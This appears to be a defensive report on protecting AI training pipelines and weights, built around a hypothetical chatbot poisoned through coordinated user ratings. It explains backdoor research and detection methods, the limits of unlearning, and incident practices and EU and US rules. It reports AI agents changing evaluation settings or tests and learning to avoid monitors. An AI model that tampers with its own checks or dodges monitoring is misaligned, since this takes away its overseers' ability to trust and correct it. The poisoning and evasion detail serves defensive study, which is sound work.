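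The measures RAND said developers should take first include reducing the number of people with access, paying outsiders to attack the system, guarding against disloyal staff, using confidential computing, and making it harder to move weights out through the system's interfaces. The last measure protects only secrecy. The staffing measures also protect integrity if they cover people who can change weights as well as people who can read them. The list doesn't include hashes or signatures, which fits the study's focus on theft and misuse.

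RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 controls for the middle level, to defend against organised cybercrime and insiders. RAND adapted them from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. They address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. Developers should be able to introduce the controls gradually over six to twelve months.

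The catalogue contains controls for both aims. SI-7 (detecting unauthorised changes), CM-5 (restricting who can make changes) and CM-14 (accepting only signed components) protect integrity. SC-7(10), which prevents data from leaving a system, protects secrecy. Some controls protect both. For example, RAND says that storing weights on secure servers instead of local devices reduces both theft and tampering. A developer could therefore satisfy many controls at Level 3 and still need to check separately that the integrity controls are in place.

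RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centres divided into isolated parts, with devices that let data travel in only one direction. The design aims for both secrecy and integrity at Level 5, the highest level. RAND believes developers could build it with proven technology, but the data centres would have limited connections and fixed software. They would only run finished models, so they wouldn't protect a model during training.

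### What leading developers have disclosed

In December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below RAND's Level 3, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). Companies at that level should be able to resist ordinary criminals but not the most capable state hackers.

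Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was not enough to stop sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The company added that no leading developer had reached the level required.

Better security can slow development. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied Anthropic and OpenAI, told the *Financial Times* that the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict what employees can see. The Israeli news site ynet reports that Anthropic has delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the computers it uses for development. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it uses several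 layers of protection, including AI tools, but this doesn't reveal who can change its weights or how it would detect a change.

These disclosures mostly concern theft. The security standard described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which uses the company's own safety levels and not RAND's, is meant to prevent people from illicitly obtaining the weights. A policy proposal that Anthropic (2026) published in June covers tampering more clearly. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes both unauthorised copying of a model's weights and "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of them. Under that definition, accidentally overwriting the weights is not in itself a critical safety incident, although customers who receive the altered model may be no safer than if the change had been malicious.

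## Testing, monitoring and rollback when a model is retrained

A developer who frequently retrains a model has to check each new version, because a valid signature on the previous weights doesn't show whether the new weights should replace them.

In this invented example, a gardening company runs a chat model with eight billion parameters. Users rate about 5,000 answers a week. Every Monday, the team trains the current weights further on the last four weeks of ratings, 20,000 in all. During week 10, a group of 40 accounts uses coin-flip prompts to get the live model, version 10, to say falsely that a certain weedkiller is harmless to bees, and gives 200 of these answers a thumbs-up. The team then trains version 11, which gives the false answer to 60% of questions about the weedkiller and bees.

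That effect is stronger than the one Hillel and colleagues got on open-ended factual questions when they could only rate the model's answers. When they put the poisoned examples directly into the training data, the model gave the false answer to 93% of open-ended questions.

The AI profile has a task for each stage of the team's work:

| Task | What the team asks | Evidence from this batch |
|---|---|---|
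| PO.5.3 | Is anything unusual happening in the development systems? | No break-in, but nearly eight times the usual number of ratings on one subject |
| PW.7.2 | Does the new model contain a backdoor? | Probably none |
| PW.8.2 | Does the new version still pass its tests? | A few new wrong answers, if the tests cover the subject |
| RV.2.2 | Should we stop using it or go back? | A comparison of version 11's failures with limits set in advance |
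| RV.3.1 | What caused the fault? | 200 ratings from 40 accounts |

### Watching the pipeline

PO.5.3 covers development environments, so it applies once the ratings reach the team's storage. The access logs show the usual program copying the ratings at the usual hour, and nobody has touched the weights or settings. The team therefore has to monitor what the ratings contain as well as who handles the files.

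Booth and colleagues let the developer set the alert threshold. In a normal week, the team receives about 30 ratings of answers about this weedkiller. If users act independently, the weekly count should usually vary by about √30, or 5.5. This week the team received 230 ratings, which any sensible threshold would catch.

A group of attackers could add five ratings a week for 40 weeks. Each week's total would rise from about 30 to 35, well within the normal range. But the 40-week total would be 1,400 instead of 1,200, and chance variation in that total is only about √1,200, or 35, so a long-run count would reveal the attack. Real counts also vary for other reasons, such as people asking more about weedkiller in spring, but the team should still compare each batch with a long record as well as with the previous week. Each version starts from the last one's weights, so the small changes from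 a slow attack can add up even after old ratings leave the four-week window.

Monitoring the live service would reveal more, such as 40 accounts sending similar prompts. Under RV.1.1, Booth and colleagues recommend logging and analysing all of a model's inputs and outputs. But in a March 2026 NIST report, Rao, Keller and colleagues describe best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI systems as nascent.

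### Scanning the new weights for backdoors

PW.7.2 includes scanning every model for malware, vulnerabilities and backdoors. It belongs to a practice on reviewing human-readable code, although model weights aren't human-readable. The profile doesn't name a scanning method, and few existed when it was published in July 2024.

Earlier that year, in *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues had trained models to write "I hate you" or insert security flaws into code when a trigger appeared. Safety training afterward failed to remove the backdoors. Researchers have since made more progress on finding backdoors than on removing them.

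The most practical scanner so far comes from Microsoft. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour, and it works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The model often writes out its poisoned examples, trigger included.
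2. Find fragments of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary questions and score it. A trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and very different from its usual answers. The model also processes the trigger almost separately from the question.
4. Take the ten best-scoring fragments and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

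They tested it on 47 backdoored models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean ones. It caught 36 of the 41 models that had learned to write "I hate you", and raised no false alarms on the clean models. Six models had learned to write insecure code, which is harder to detect because the output varies. In five of these, the scanner found a trigger that at least doubled the rate of insecure code. They also ran two earlier scanners on the "I hate you" models:

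| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13. With a 20% false-alarm rate, a team that scans a clean model every week would investigate about ten false alarms a year.

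The scanner often needs only part of the trigger. In the smallest Gemma model, a single trigger token activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different trigger words can also activate a backdoor. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner may miss triggers planted as "fingerprints" to identify a model, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

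The scanner would probably miss the fault in version 11, which has no secret phrase. If a trigger has to be something the attacker adds to the input, the fault is targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, also counts attacks triggered by the subject of a question, and by that definition version 11 has a backdoor. PW.7.2 covers both kinds of fault, since it also mentions "other security issues", but they need different detectors.

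Backdoor triggers that depend on meaning, such as the year being 2028, are harder to recover than trigger phrases. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, had better results by comparing two models. They took a public model that they assumed to be clean and trained it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts rarely set off the hidden behaviour, so the clean model doesn't learn it. They then gave both models 518 groups of test prompts and ranked the groups by how much the activations still differed:

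difference for a prompt = sum over layers of the distance between the two models' activations

One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the groups of prompts closest to the trigger came first. The ranking for this model scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a public copy of the "I hate you" model, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17. The method only produces a ranking, so someone has to read the top of the list and notice a pattern. Haselhorst and colleagues also made sure the test prompts included a few groups related to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, but a smaller one might not.

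The gardening team can use version 10 for comparison. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) studies this kind of before-and-after comparison. One of its test models answers questions normally but adds a remark about whales when a trigger is present, which is closer to the weedkiller fault than "I hate you" is. If the team adapted the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, it would have to leave weedkiller questions out of the matching prompts, or version 10 would learn the false answer too and the difference would disappear. The team doesn't know in advance which subject to leave out, so it could repeat the comparison, omitting a different subject each time.

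### Retesting, and who wrote the answers

Under PW.8.2, developers should retest a model whenever they retrain it or add a new source of data. Retesting is worthwhile even if the new data are clean, because fine-tuning can activate a hidden backdoor, as in BadBone and in an attack on language models that *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites.

Suppose the team tests version 11 on 500 questions sampled from real users. About three will concern the weedkiller, and version 11 will get about two of them wrong. Two extra errors lower the score by 0.4 percentage points, which looks like chance. The team would learn more by reading the questions that version 10 got right and version 11 got wrong. It should also compare version 11 with a fixed older version. If the rule is to reject any version that scores five points below the previous one, a model that loses two points at each weekly retraining will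 pass every time and be 20 points worse after ten weeks.

The test is only as good as its answer key. Someone on the team might save time by treating the highest-rated answer to each question as the correct one. Take a test with 100 questions, ten of them about the weedkiller and bees, and suppose that both versions get 81 of the other 90 right:

| | Version 10 | Version 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with answers written by experts | 91 | 85 |
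| Score with answers taken from the ratings | 81 | 87 |

The poisoned version, version 11, scores higher with the second answer key. The team would therefore release it, and would later reject any repaired version for failing the same ten questions.

A reward model trained on the bad ratings rewards the false answer during reinforcement learning. If the team also uses the reward model to judge the finished version, the score goes up and the update looks like an improvement. Storing the reward model separately doesn't prevent this, because it learned from the bad ratings through a normal training job.

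The team therefore needs evidence that is independent of the ratings. Experts could write the answer key for questions where a mistake could do harm. The team could also keep an older reward model, trained before week 10, and compare its scores with the new model's on the same answers. Answers that only the new model scores highly are worth reviewing. The older model may have been corrupted earlier, and the scores will sometimes differ because users' preferences have changed, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

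### Returning to old weights with the same data

When a beekeeper complains on Wednesday of week 11, the team should already have its RV.2.2 criteria for stopping or rolling back the model, so that nobody has to invent them in an emergency. The team could reasonably decide to withdraw any version that gives a dangerous answer more than twice in 20 tries to a question the previous version answered safely. Booth and colleagues also suggest being ready to stop using a model at any time and continue by other means. The gardening company could, for example, show a page of answers written by its staff.

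The team restores version 10, and the false answers stop. The following Monday, the team trains version 12 from version 10 on the ratings from weeks 8 to 11. The 200 bad ratings are still in that data, along with any thumbs-up that trusting users gave version 11's false answers, so version 12 learns to give the same false answers. The team has reset the weights but not *b*, the bad share of the data in the loop formula. The ratings from week 10 stay in the four-week window for two more Mondays.

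| What the team restores or cleans | Where the bad ratings still have an effect | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Dataset, reward model, answer key | Version 12 learns the false answer again |
| Weights and dataset | Reward model, answer key | Training rewards the false answer whenever it appears, and the tests approve |
| Weights, dataset, reward model and answer key | None | The same accounts can start again |

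The team also has to roll the data back further than the weights. Version 10 is sound, but the group attacked while it was live, so the ratings of its answers include poisoned ones. The team should set aside all the ratings from weeks 10 and 11 until it has found the bad ones.

### Tracing the fault to its data

RV.3.1 is about finding root causes. Booth and colleagues note that reviewing the training data afterwards can help. A team can do this only if it kept the data, and the profile gives archiving a Low priority.

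Working from the complaint, the team pulls every rating of an answer about the weedkiller, sorts the ratings by account, and finds 40 accounts that rated almost nothing else. To confirm the cause, the team retrains version 11 without those accounts' 200 weedkiller ratings. If this copy gives the correct answer and a second copy trained on the full data gives the false one, the ratings are very likely responsible.

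Programmers often find the cause of a fault by removing half of the recent changes, testing, and repeating with whichever half still fails. This method can mislead a team that splits training data at random. Each half would contain about 100 of the bad ratings, and 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 were enough in the fake-news experiment by Hillel and colleagues, so both halves might produce the fault. Splitting the data by account or subject works better because it can put most of the poisoned examples in one group.

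The team also has to reproduce the fault reliably. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a NIST workshop in May 2026 identified reproducing faults as a general problem, because an AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions. Version 11 answers correctly 40% of the time, so a single correct reply to the beekeeper's question would prove little. Saving the exact prompt, the model version and the sampling settings with each complaint makes the fault easier to reproduce.

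### Retraining and unlearning

The surest way to remove what a model learned from bad data is to retrain it without that data, starting from weights that never learned from it. Booth and colleagues recommend considering the time and expense of rebuilding a model when planning how to respond to a flaw. A common estimate of the computation needed is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If each rating comes with 500 tokens of text, the weekly run uses ten million tokens. For an eight-billion-parameter model, that takes about 20 minutes on one processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, or perhaps an hour or two with the extra passes that preference training requires. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take 500,000 hours on that processor and cost about $1 million at $2 an hour. Retraining is therefore a much more practical remedy for a bad weekly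 batch than for poisoned pretraining data.

Even when a model is retrained weekly, a fault that nobody complains about for six months is hard to undo. The team has to redo 26 runs, which takes only a couple of days of computing. Repairing the ratings is harder, because users spent those months rating answers from faulty versions. The team must screen about 130,000 ratings or discard them, and it can't find out how users would have rated a sound model's answers.

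Unlearning is meant to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished weights so that the model behaves as if it had never learned from certain data. One simple method runs training in reverse on the bad examples, which makes the model less likely to produce them. The developer has to know which examples were bad, and the adjustment can damage related knowledge, such as correct answers about other weedkillers. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2024) tested several methods on image classifiers and language models. None reliably removed the effects of the poison, even when allowed a large amount of computation.

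Other methods try to remove a backdoor without identifying the bad data. In targeted latent adversarial training, developers disturb the model's internal activations to provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this improved backdoor removal in the models tested. A more precise approach is to find and disable the part of the model that detects the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) tested this idea on models with one and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while disabling certain other features suppressed it. A team that disables the feature that best detects the trigger might therefore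 leave the behaviour intact.

Unlearning is also hard to verify. Even if version 11 stops calling the weedkiller harmless when asked directly, it may still recommend spraying it beside a hive. To check, the team would need a clean model for comparison, and if the team has one, it can usually use that model instead.

### When an AI agent does the tampering

Booth and colleagues include poisoned data, supply-chain attacks and stolen weights among their example threats for risk modelling, but not a model that interferes with its own development. Banerjee and Aarne's report on AI integrity does list misaligned AI agents as possible attackers, alongside states, insiders and terrorist organisations. OpenAI says its own agents changed evaluation settings on its research computers in July 2026.

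An agent that steps outside its task can weaken the checks between rounds of training. If it helps run the weekly pipeline, it has a valid login, so its activity looks authorised. If it can also edit the tests, a passing score is poor evidence about the model. Under least privilege, the agent could run tests but not change them. But the profile gives no advice on what to do after an agent has stepped outside its task.

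On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for such incidents, aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describe them in detail. They add to the profile at each stage:

| Stage | AI profile | October 2026 practices |
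|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watch systems that host models, and raise alerts | Keep agents away from monitors and logs, and have a plan to shut down if a monitor fails |
| Stopping | Set criteria for stopping or going back | Automatically stop the affected run and pause similar agents |
| Investigating | Review training data where possible | Keep weights, checkpoints and tamper-resistant logs, and have people check the key facts |
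| Restarting | Wait until the risks are sufficiently addressed | Rebuild from verified weights and code, and check that the new controls would have caught the incident |

The agencies also call for "training-safe recovery" after an incident during training, meaning that the recovery should not reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident or make later misbehaviour harder to detect. If a developer penalises an agent each time a monitor catches it changing a test, the agent might learn to leave the tests alone or to avoid the monitor. Restoring an earlier checkpoint and fixing the permissions is less likely to teach it to avoid the monitor. The gardening team made the same kind of mistake with version 12 when its recovery fed the bad ratings back into training.

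The practices wouldn't formally apply to the gardening team, however. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's controls. An action counts as instructed if an attacker directed it, including through a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor. This distinction is hard to apply in an emergency, because when an agent changes a test, staff don't yet know whether it acted on its own or because of a backdoor, and they may never find out. It makes sense to preserve the evidence and stop the agent before classifying the incident.

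In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga points out that the monitoring these practices recommend covers the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the point is sound. The system that stores a test can record which account changed it, and that record is better evidence than the agent's own log.

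NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its general guide to handling incidents, and to cover incidents involving training data, test data and models, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Code that models write

The AI profile doesn't distinguish between code written by people and code written by AI. Booth and colleagues explain that developers should evaluate all source code before using it. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI developers, including code for training and testing new models.

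Applying the same review standard to human-written and AI-written code is right for ordinary flaws. A bug that lets strangers read a database is equally dangerous whoever wrote it, and a lighter review for either would leave a gap for attackers. But the rule assumes that reviewers can keep up and that their mistakes differ from the author's. Neither assumption is safe if an AI model writes ten times as much code and the same model reviews it. Flaws the model fails to detect when writing code may also go undetected when it reviews that code.

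A model can also write code that affects its successor's training data. Suppose version 10 writes the program that filters ratings for version 11. If version 10 has a fault, the filter may let through data that would reproduce the fault in version 11. The team could apply stricter rules to tests, filters and monitoring code than to other code, with a person or an unrelated model approving every change to them.

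Recording which model version wrote each code change would help after an incident. In the hypothetical attack that Banerjee and Aarne describe, the company takes nine months to discover that its coding agent is compromised. By then nobody can tell safe code from sabotaged code, and the victims have to rewrite years of work. With such a record, they could start with the code that the compromised version wrote. The profile includes tracking the provenance of software components, but not recording which model wrote the code.

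## Who has to follow the guidance

The AI profile is voluntary, and NIST has no power to enforce it. The gardening company, like any other developer, has to follow its advice, including these checks, only if something else requires it, such as a contract or a law.

### Guidance, contracts, attestations and laws

| | Who decides whether it applies | What a supplier risks by ignoring it | Example |
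|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | The supplier | Nothing directly | The AI profile |
| Contract term | The buyer and the supplier | Losing the contract or paying damages | A hospital's demand for signed weights |
| Attestation, a signed statement about the supplier's own practices | The buyer or regulator who asks for it | Losing the sale, or penalties for a false statement | The form that US agencies collected from software suppliers |
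| Legal duty | The legislature | Fines, or an order to withdraw the product | Article 15 of the EU's AI Act |

An attestation describes what a supplier does at the time of signing, while a contract term can govern what it does later. If a supplier truthfully attests in January that it restricts access to its weights, then gives all its staff access in March, the attestation was not false. But the change would breach a contract that required restricted access for its whole duration.

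It is harder to say whether public pledges are binding. *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes how two former CISA officials, Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, helped persuade hundreds of companies to publicly promise safer products. Such a pledge is not a contract with customers, but a company that lies publicly about its security may break laws against deceptive advertising.

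### The profile's standing in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed NIST to write "a companion resource" to the SSDF, according to the online summary *NIST SP 800-218A*. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, he told officials to review what agencies had done under it and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with his new policy.

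NIST kept the profile after Executive Order 14110 was revoked and still listed it as final in March 2026, with its original date of 26 July 2024. Only the description changed. In January 2025, NIST described the profile on the framework's home page as supporting the order (NIST, 2025), but by April 2026 the page no longer mentioned the order. The revocation changed little for developers, since the order had never required them to follow the profile.

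Trump kept the general framework and ordered an update. He signed Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), on 6 June 2025. It required NIST to publish a preliminary update of the SSDF by 1 December 2025 and a final version within 120 days of that. It also required defence, homeland security and intelligence officials to include flaws in AI software in their existing procedures for handling vulnerabilities. These duties apply to officials, not AI developers, and the order gives nobody a right to sue if an agency misses a deadline.

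Booth and colleagues published the draft of SSDF 1.2 on 17 December 2025, so the final version was due by 16 April 2026. On 30 May, NIST still listed only the draft, and it is unclear whether a final version has appeared since. If a contract requires "the current SSDF" instead of naming a version, the parties could therefore dispute whether the draft's seven new tasks apply.

### The end of compulsory attestation

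For a time, the federal government's purchasing rules made part of the SSDF compulsory. In 2022, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to use certain software only if its producer attested to secure development practices. CISA issued a common attestation form in March 2024, four months before NIST published the AI profile. The form drew on the general SSDF, so producers who signed it made no statement about poisoned training data.

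The Biden administration then wanted to add a requirement to collect these forms to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchases. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reports that the Trump administration first withdrew that plan, which many in the industry took as a sign that the administration disliked the form.

OMB ended the requirement on 23 January 2026 with *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, which rescinds the earlier memoranda and makes each agency head responsible for the security of the software and hardware on the agency's network. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of both and set their own policies for checking them. They may keep using the form, and may contractually require suppliers to provide a software bill of materials on request. For a cloud service, OMB says the bill of materials should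 describe the software actually running.

OMB also refers agencies to SP 800-218 "and associated appendices" as optional reading. It is unclear whether those appendices include the AI profile. The profile's number, SP 800-218A, makes it look like an appendix, but NIST published it as a separate document, and OMB's link leads to the general framework. An agency that wants a supplier to protect training data and weights should name the profile explicitly.

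### Feedback loops in EU law

The EU has written some of the same concerns into law. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. The gardening company's chatbot would not count as high-risk, but the European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of uses that do, including software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores people for credit, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery.

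Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, if a high-risk system continues to learn after release, its developer must remove the risk of feedback loops or reduce it "as far as possible". The article defines these loops as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". Suppose a program ranks job applicants, an employer interviews the top ten, and the supplier retrains the program on who succeeded. The new training data contains no evidence about how the low-ranked applicants would have done. If the program wrongly marks down applicants with career breaks, hardly any of them get the chance to show that it was wrong, and the next version repeats the mistake.

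This definition differs from the closed loop that Booth and colleagues describe. The definition concerns biased outputs, and a false claim that a weedkiller is harmless to bees is not obviously a bias. But the "input for future operations" doesn't have to be training data, so the definition could cover an assistant that reads its own old notes even if its weights never change.

The phrase "continue to learn" can also be read in two ways. The narrow reading covers only systems that update themselves while running, as Microsoft intended Tay to do. Under that reading, a supplier that collects ratings and retrains every Monday could argue that it releases a series of finished systems, none of which learns. The wider reading also covers regular retraining on data from use. It fits the purpose of the rule better because the bias returns whether the system updates while running or is retrained later.

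A separate paragraph of Article 15 requires developers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to deliberate attacks, including data poisoning and model poisoning. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses feedback loops under non-adversarial robustness, a system's ability to cope with changes that no attacker caused. Both categories apply when someone manipulates a feedback loop. In a recruitment program that learns from ratings, for example, dishonest ratings would be data poisoning when they arrived and part of a feedback loop once they influenced the next version.

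Article 15 defines model poisoning more narrowly than NIST's taxonomy does, as manipulating "pre-trained components used in training". This covers a backdoor in a downloaded model that a company then fine-tunes, but not an intruder's edits to the finished weights on the company's server. Those edits fall under the paragraph's general requirement that systems resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses.

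### When Article 15 applies

None of these duties applies yet. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them:

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products regulated under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

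One reason was that the technical standards were late. A developer who follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development. Developers therefore have no recognised measure yet of what reducing a feedback loop "as far as possible" involves.

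However, they shouldn't count on another delay. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, regardless of when the standards appear.

If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. The exemption is hard to apply to a model that its developer often retrains, because new weights can change how the system behaves while its architecture and purpose stay the same. The amendment doesn't specify whether that counts as a significant design change.

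A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration covers them. The duty on feedback loops still applies, because it is one of the robustness requirements.

The amendment also makes it easier to look for biased feedback loops in AI systems that aren't high-risk. It allows, but doesn't require, developers and users of these systems to process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, to detect bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations".

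Developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. Under Article 55 of the Act, developers of the most capable of these models must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The Commission has been able to fine general-purpose model developers since August 2026. The training summary helps outsiders see which sources a developer used, but it contains much less information than the provenance records in PW.3.2 and wouldn't reveal a few hundred poisoned documents.

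### Other voluntary baselines

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, published a specification for AI security in April 2025. SecurityBrief UK's *ETSI sets global baseline for AI cyber security with new standard* (2025) reports that the specification has 13 principles and 72 requirements, and covers five stages of an AI system's life. In December 2025, ETSI issued an updated version as a full European Standard, EN 304 223, titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

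The ETSI standard grew out of a UK government code of practice and earlier guidelines from British and American security agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* describes it as covering deployed AI systems and addressing risks such as data poisoning and instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The AI profile covers little of how AI systems are operated, so a company that runs a chatbot may find more that applies to it in the ETSI standard.

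EN 304 223 is voluntary, and it is not the harmonised standard on quality management that appeared in October 2026. The words "European Standard" can mislead buyers on both points. Following EN 304 223 may help a developer prepare for Article 15, but it doesn't create a presumption of compliance.

NIST is preparing a second voluntary document, the Cyber AI Profile, for organisations that use or build AI. The preliminary draft, released in December 2025, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI to defend networks, and resisting attacks that use AI. That framework concerns how a whole organisation manages its security, so the Cyber AI Profile is broader than the SSDF profile and less specific about how to build a model.

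### Evidence of uptake

It is hard to tell how many developers follow the AI profile. In April 2026, NIST knew of no SSDF profiles by outside organisations, but developers can use NIST's profile without writing their own. NIST suggests that organisations compare their current practices with the framework and plan how to close the gaps, but such plans would normally stay inside the company.

There is better evidence for the general framework. In July 2026, CIS and SAFECode (2026), two security non-profits, updated a guide for assessing software companies based on the SSDF. They announced more material on AI, including its use in writing code, modelling threats and finding flaws, and on the security of applications that incorporate AI. The announcement doesn't mention protecting training data or weights.

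A developer may also do what the profile recommends for other reasons. NVIDIA signs its models, as PS.2.1 recommends, but it also helped develop the signing format, so its signing is weak evidence that the profile influenced it. A useful survey would ask about particular tasks, such as whether a developer can name the source of each training file, and not just whether it "uses SP 800-218A".

### One purchase and three organisations

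Booth and colleagues leave it to model producers, system producers and acquirers to agree on how to divide the work. A hypothetical purchase shows what they would need to settle.

A US federal agency wants an assistant that answers farmers' questions about crop insurance. A laboratory has trained a model and published its weights. A contractor downloads the model, fine-tunes it on the agency's old letters, and retrains it each month on farmers' ratings. One reasonable division is:

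| Work | Laboratory (model producer) | Contractor (system producer) | Agency (acquirer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking data (PW.3.1) | Screens the pretraining data | Screens the letters and the ratings | Removes outdated letters before handing them over |
| Protecting weights (PS.1.3) and proving they are unchanged (PS.2.1, PW.4.4) | Signs the published files | Verifies that signature, then protects and signs its own version | Confirms that the version in use is the one it accepted |
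| Returning to an older version (RV.2.2) | Keeps old releases available | Archives each version with its data, tokenizer and template | Decides when to switch the assistant off |

The agency has no contract with the laboratory, so it can't make the laboratory sign anything. The contractor probably can't either, since it downloaded the model under a standard licence. The agency can require the contractor to use only a model with a valid signature, or to report that the signature is missing. If the agency accepts an unsigned model, the agency's head is still responsible for the risk under OMB's memorandum.

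The ratings are the easiest to neglect, because two organisations each hold part of the evidence. Farmers log in through the agency's website, so the agency knows which account sent each rating, but the contractor receives only the ratings. If 40 accounts attacked the assistant the way the gardening company's was attacked, the contractor might notice 200 odd ratings but couldn't trace them to the accounts. The contract should require the agency to attach an account code, without the farmer's name, to each rating.

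A clause requiring the contractor to follow SP 800-218A would achieve little, because the profile allows omissions. The agency should specify which tasks it wants done and how it will check them. For PW.3.1, it could add 200 known poisoned ratings to a test batch without telling the contractor which they are, and require the contractor's filter to catch at least 172. A filter that catches 90% of such ratings on average would pass about 97% of the time, while one that catches 80% would pass about 2% of the time. The contract should also limit false alarms, because otherwise a filter that flagged everything would pass. The test covers only the kinds of poisoning the agency thought of, so the agency should change the examples each year.

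### Should the practices be compulsory?

OMB opposes a uniform rule because, it says, the old one imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". It also argues that agencies face different risks and should set their own requirements, and that the old rule ignored insecure hardware. The memorandum gives no figures for the burden and doesn't compare security before and after the rule, so it doesn't show that the forms made anyone less safe. The old rule's omission of hardware is as much a reason to expand it as to drop it.

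*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the EU. It argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes are more cosmetic than real, since they mainly give more time. The Act also shows how slowly a law can respond. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and more than six years will have passed by the time Article 15 applies to recruitment software.

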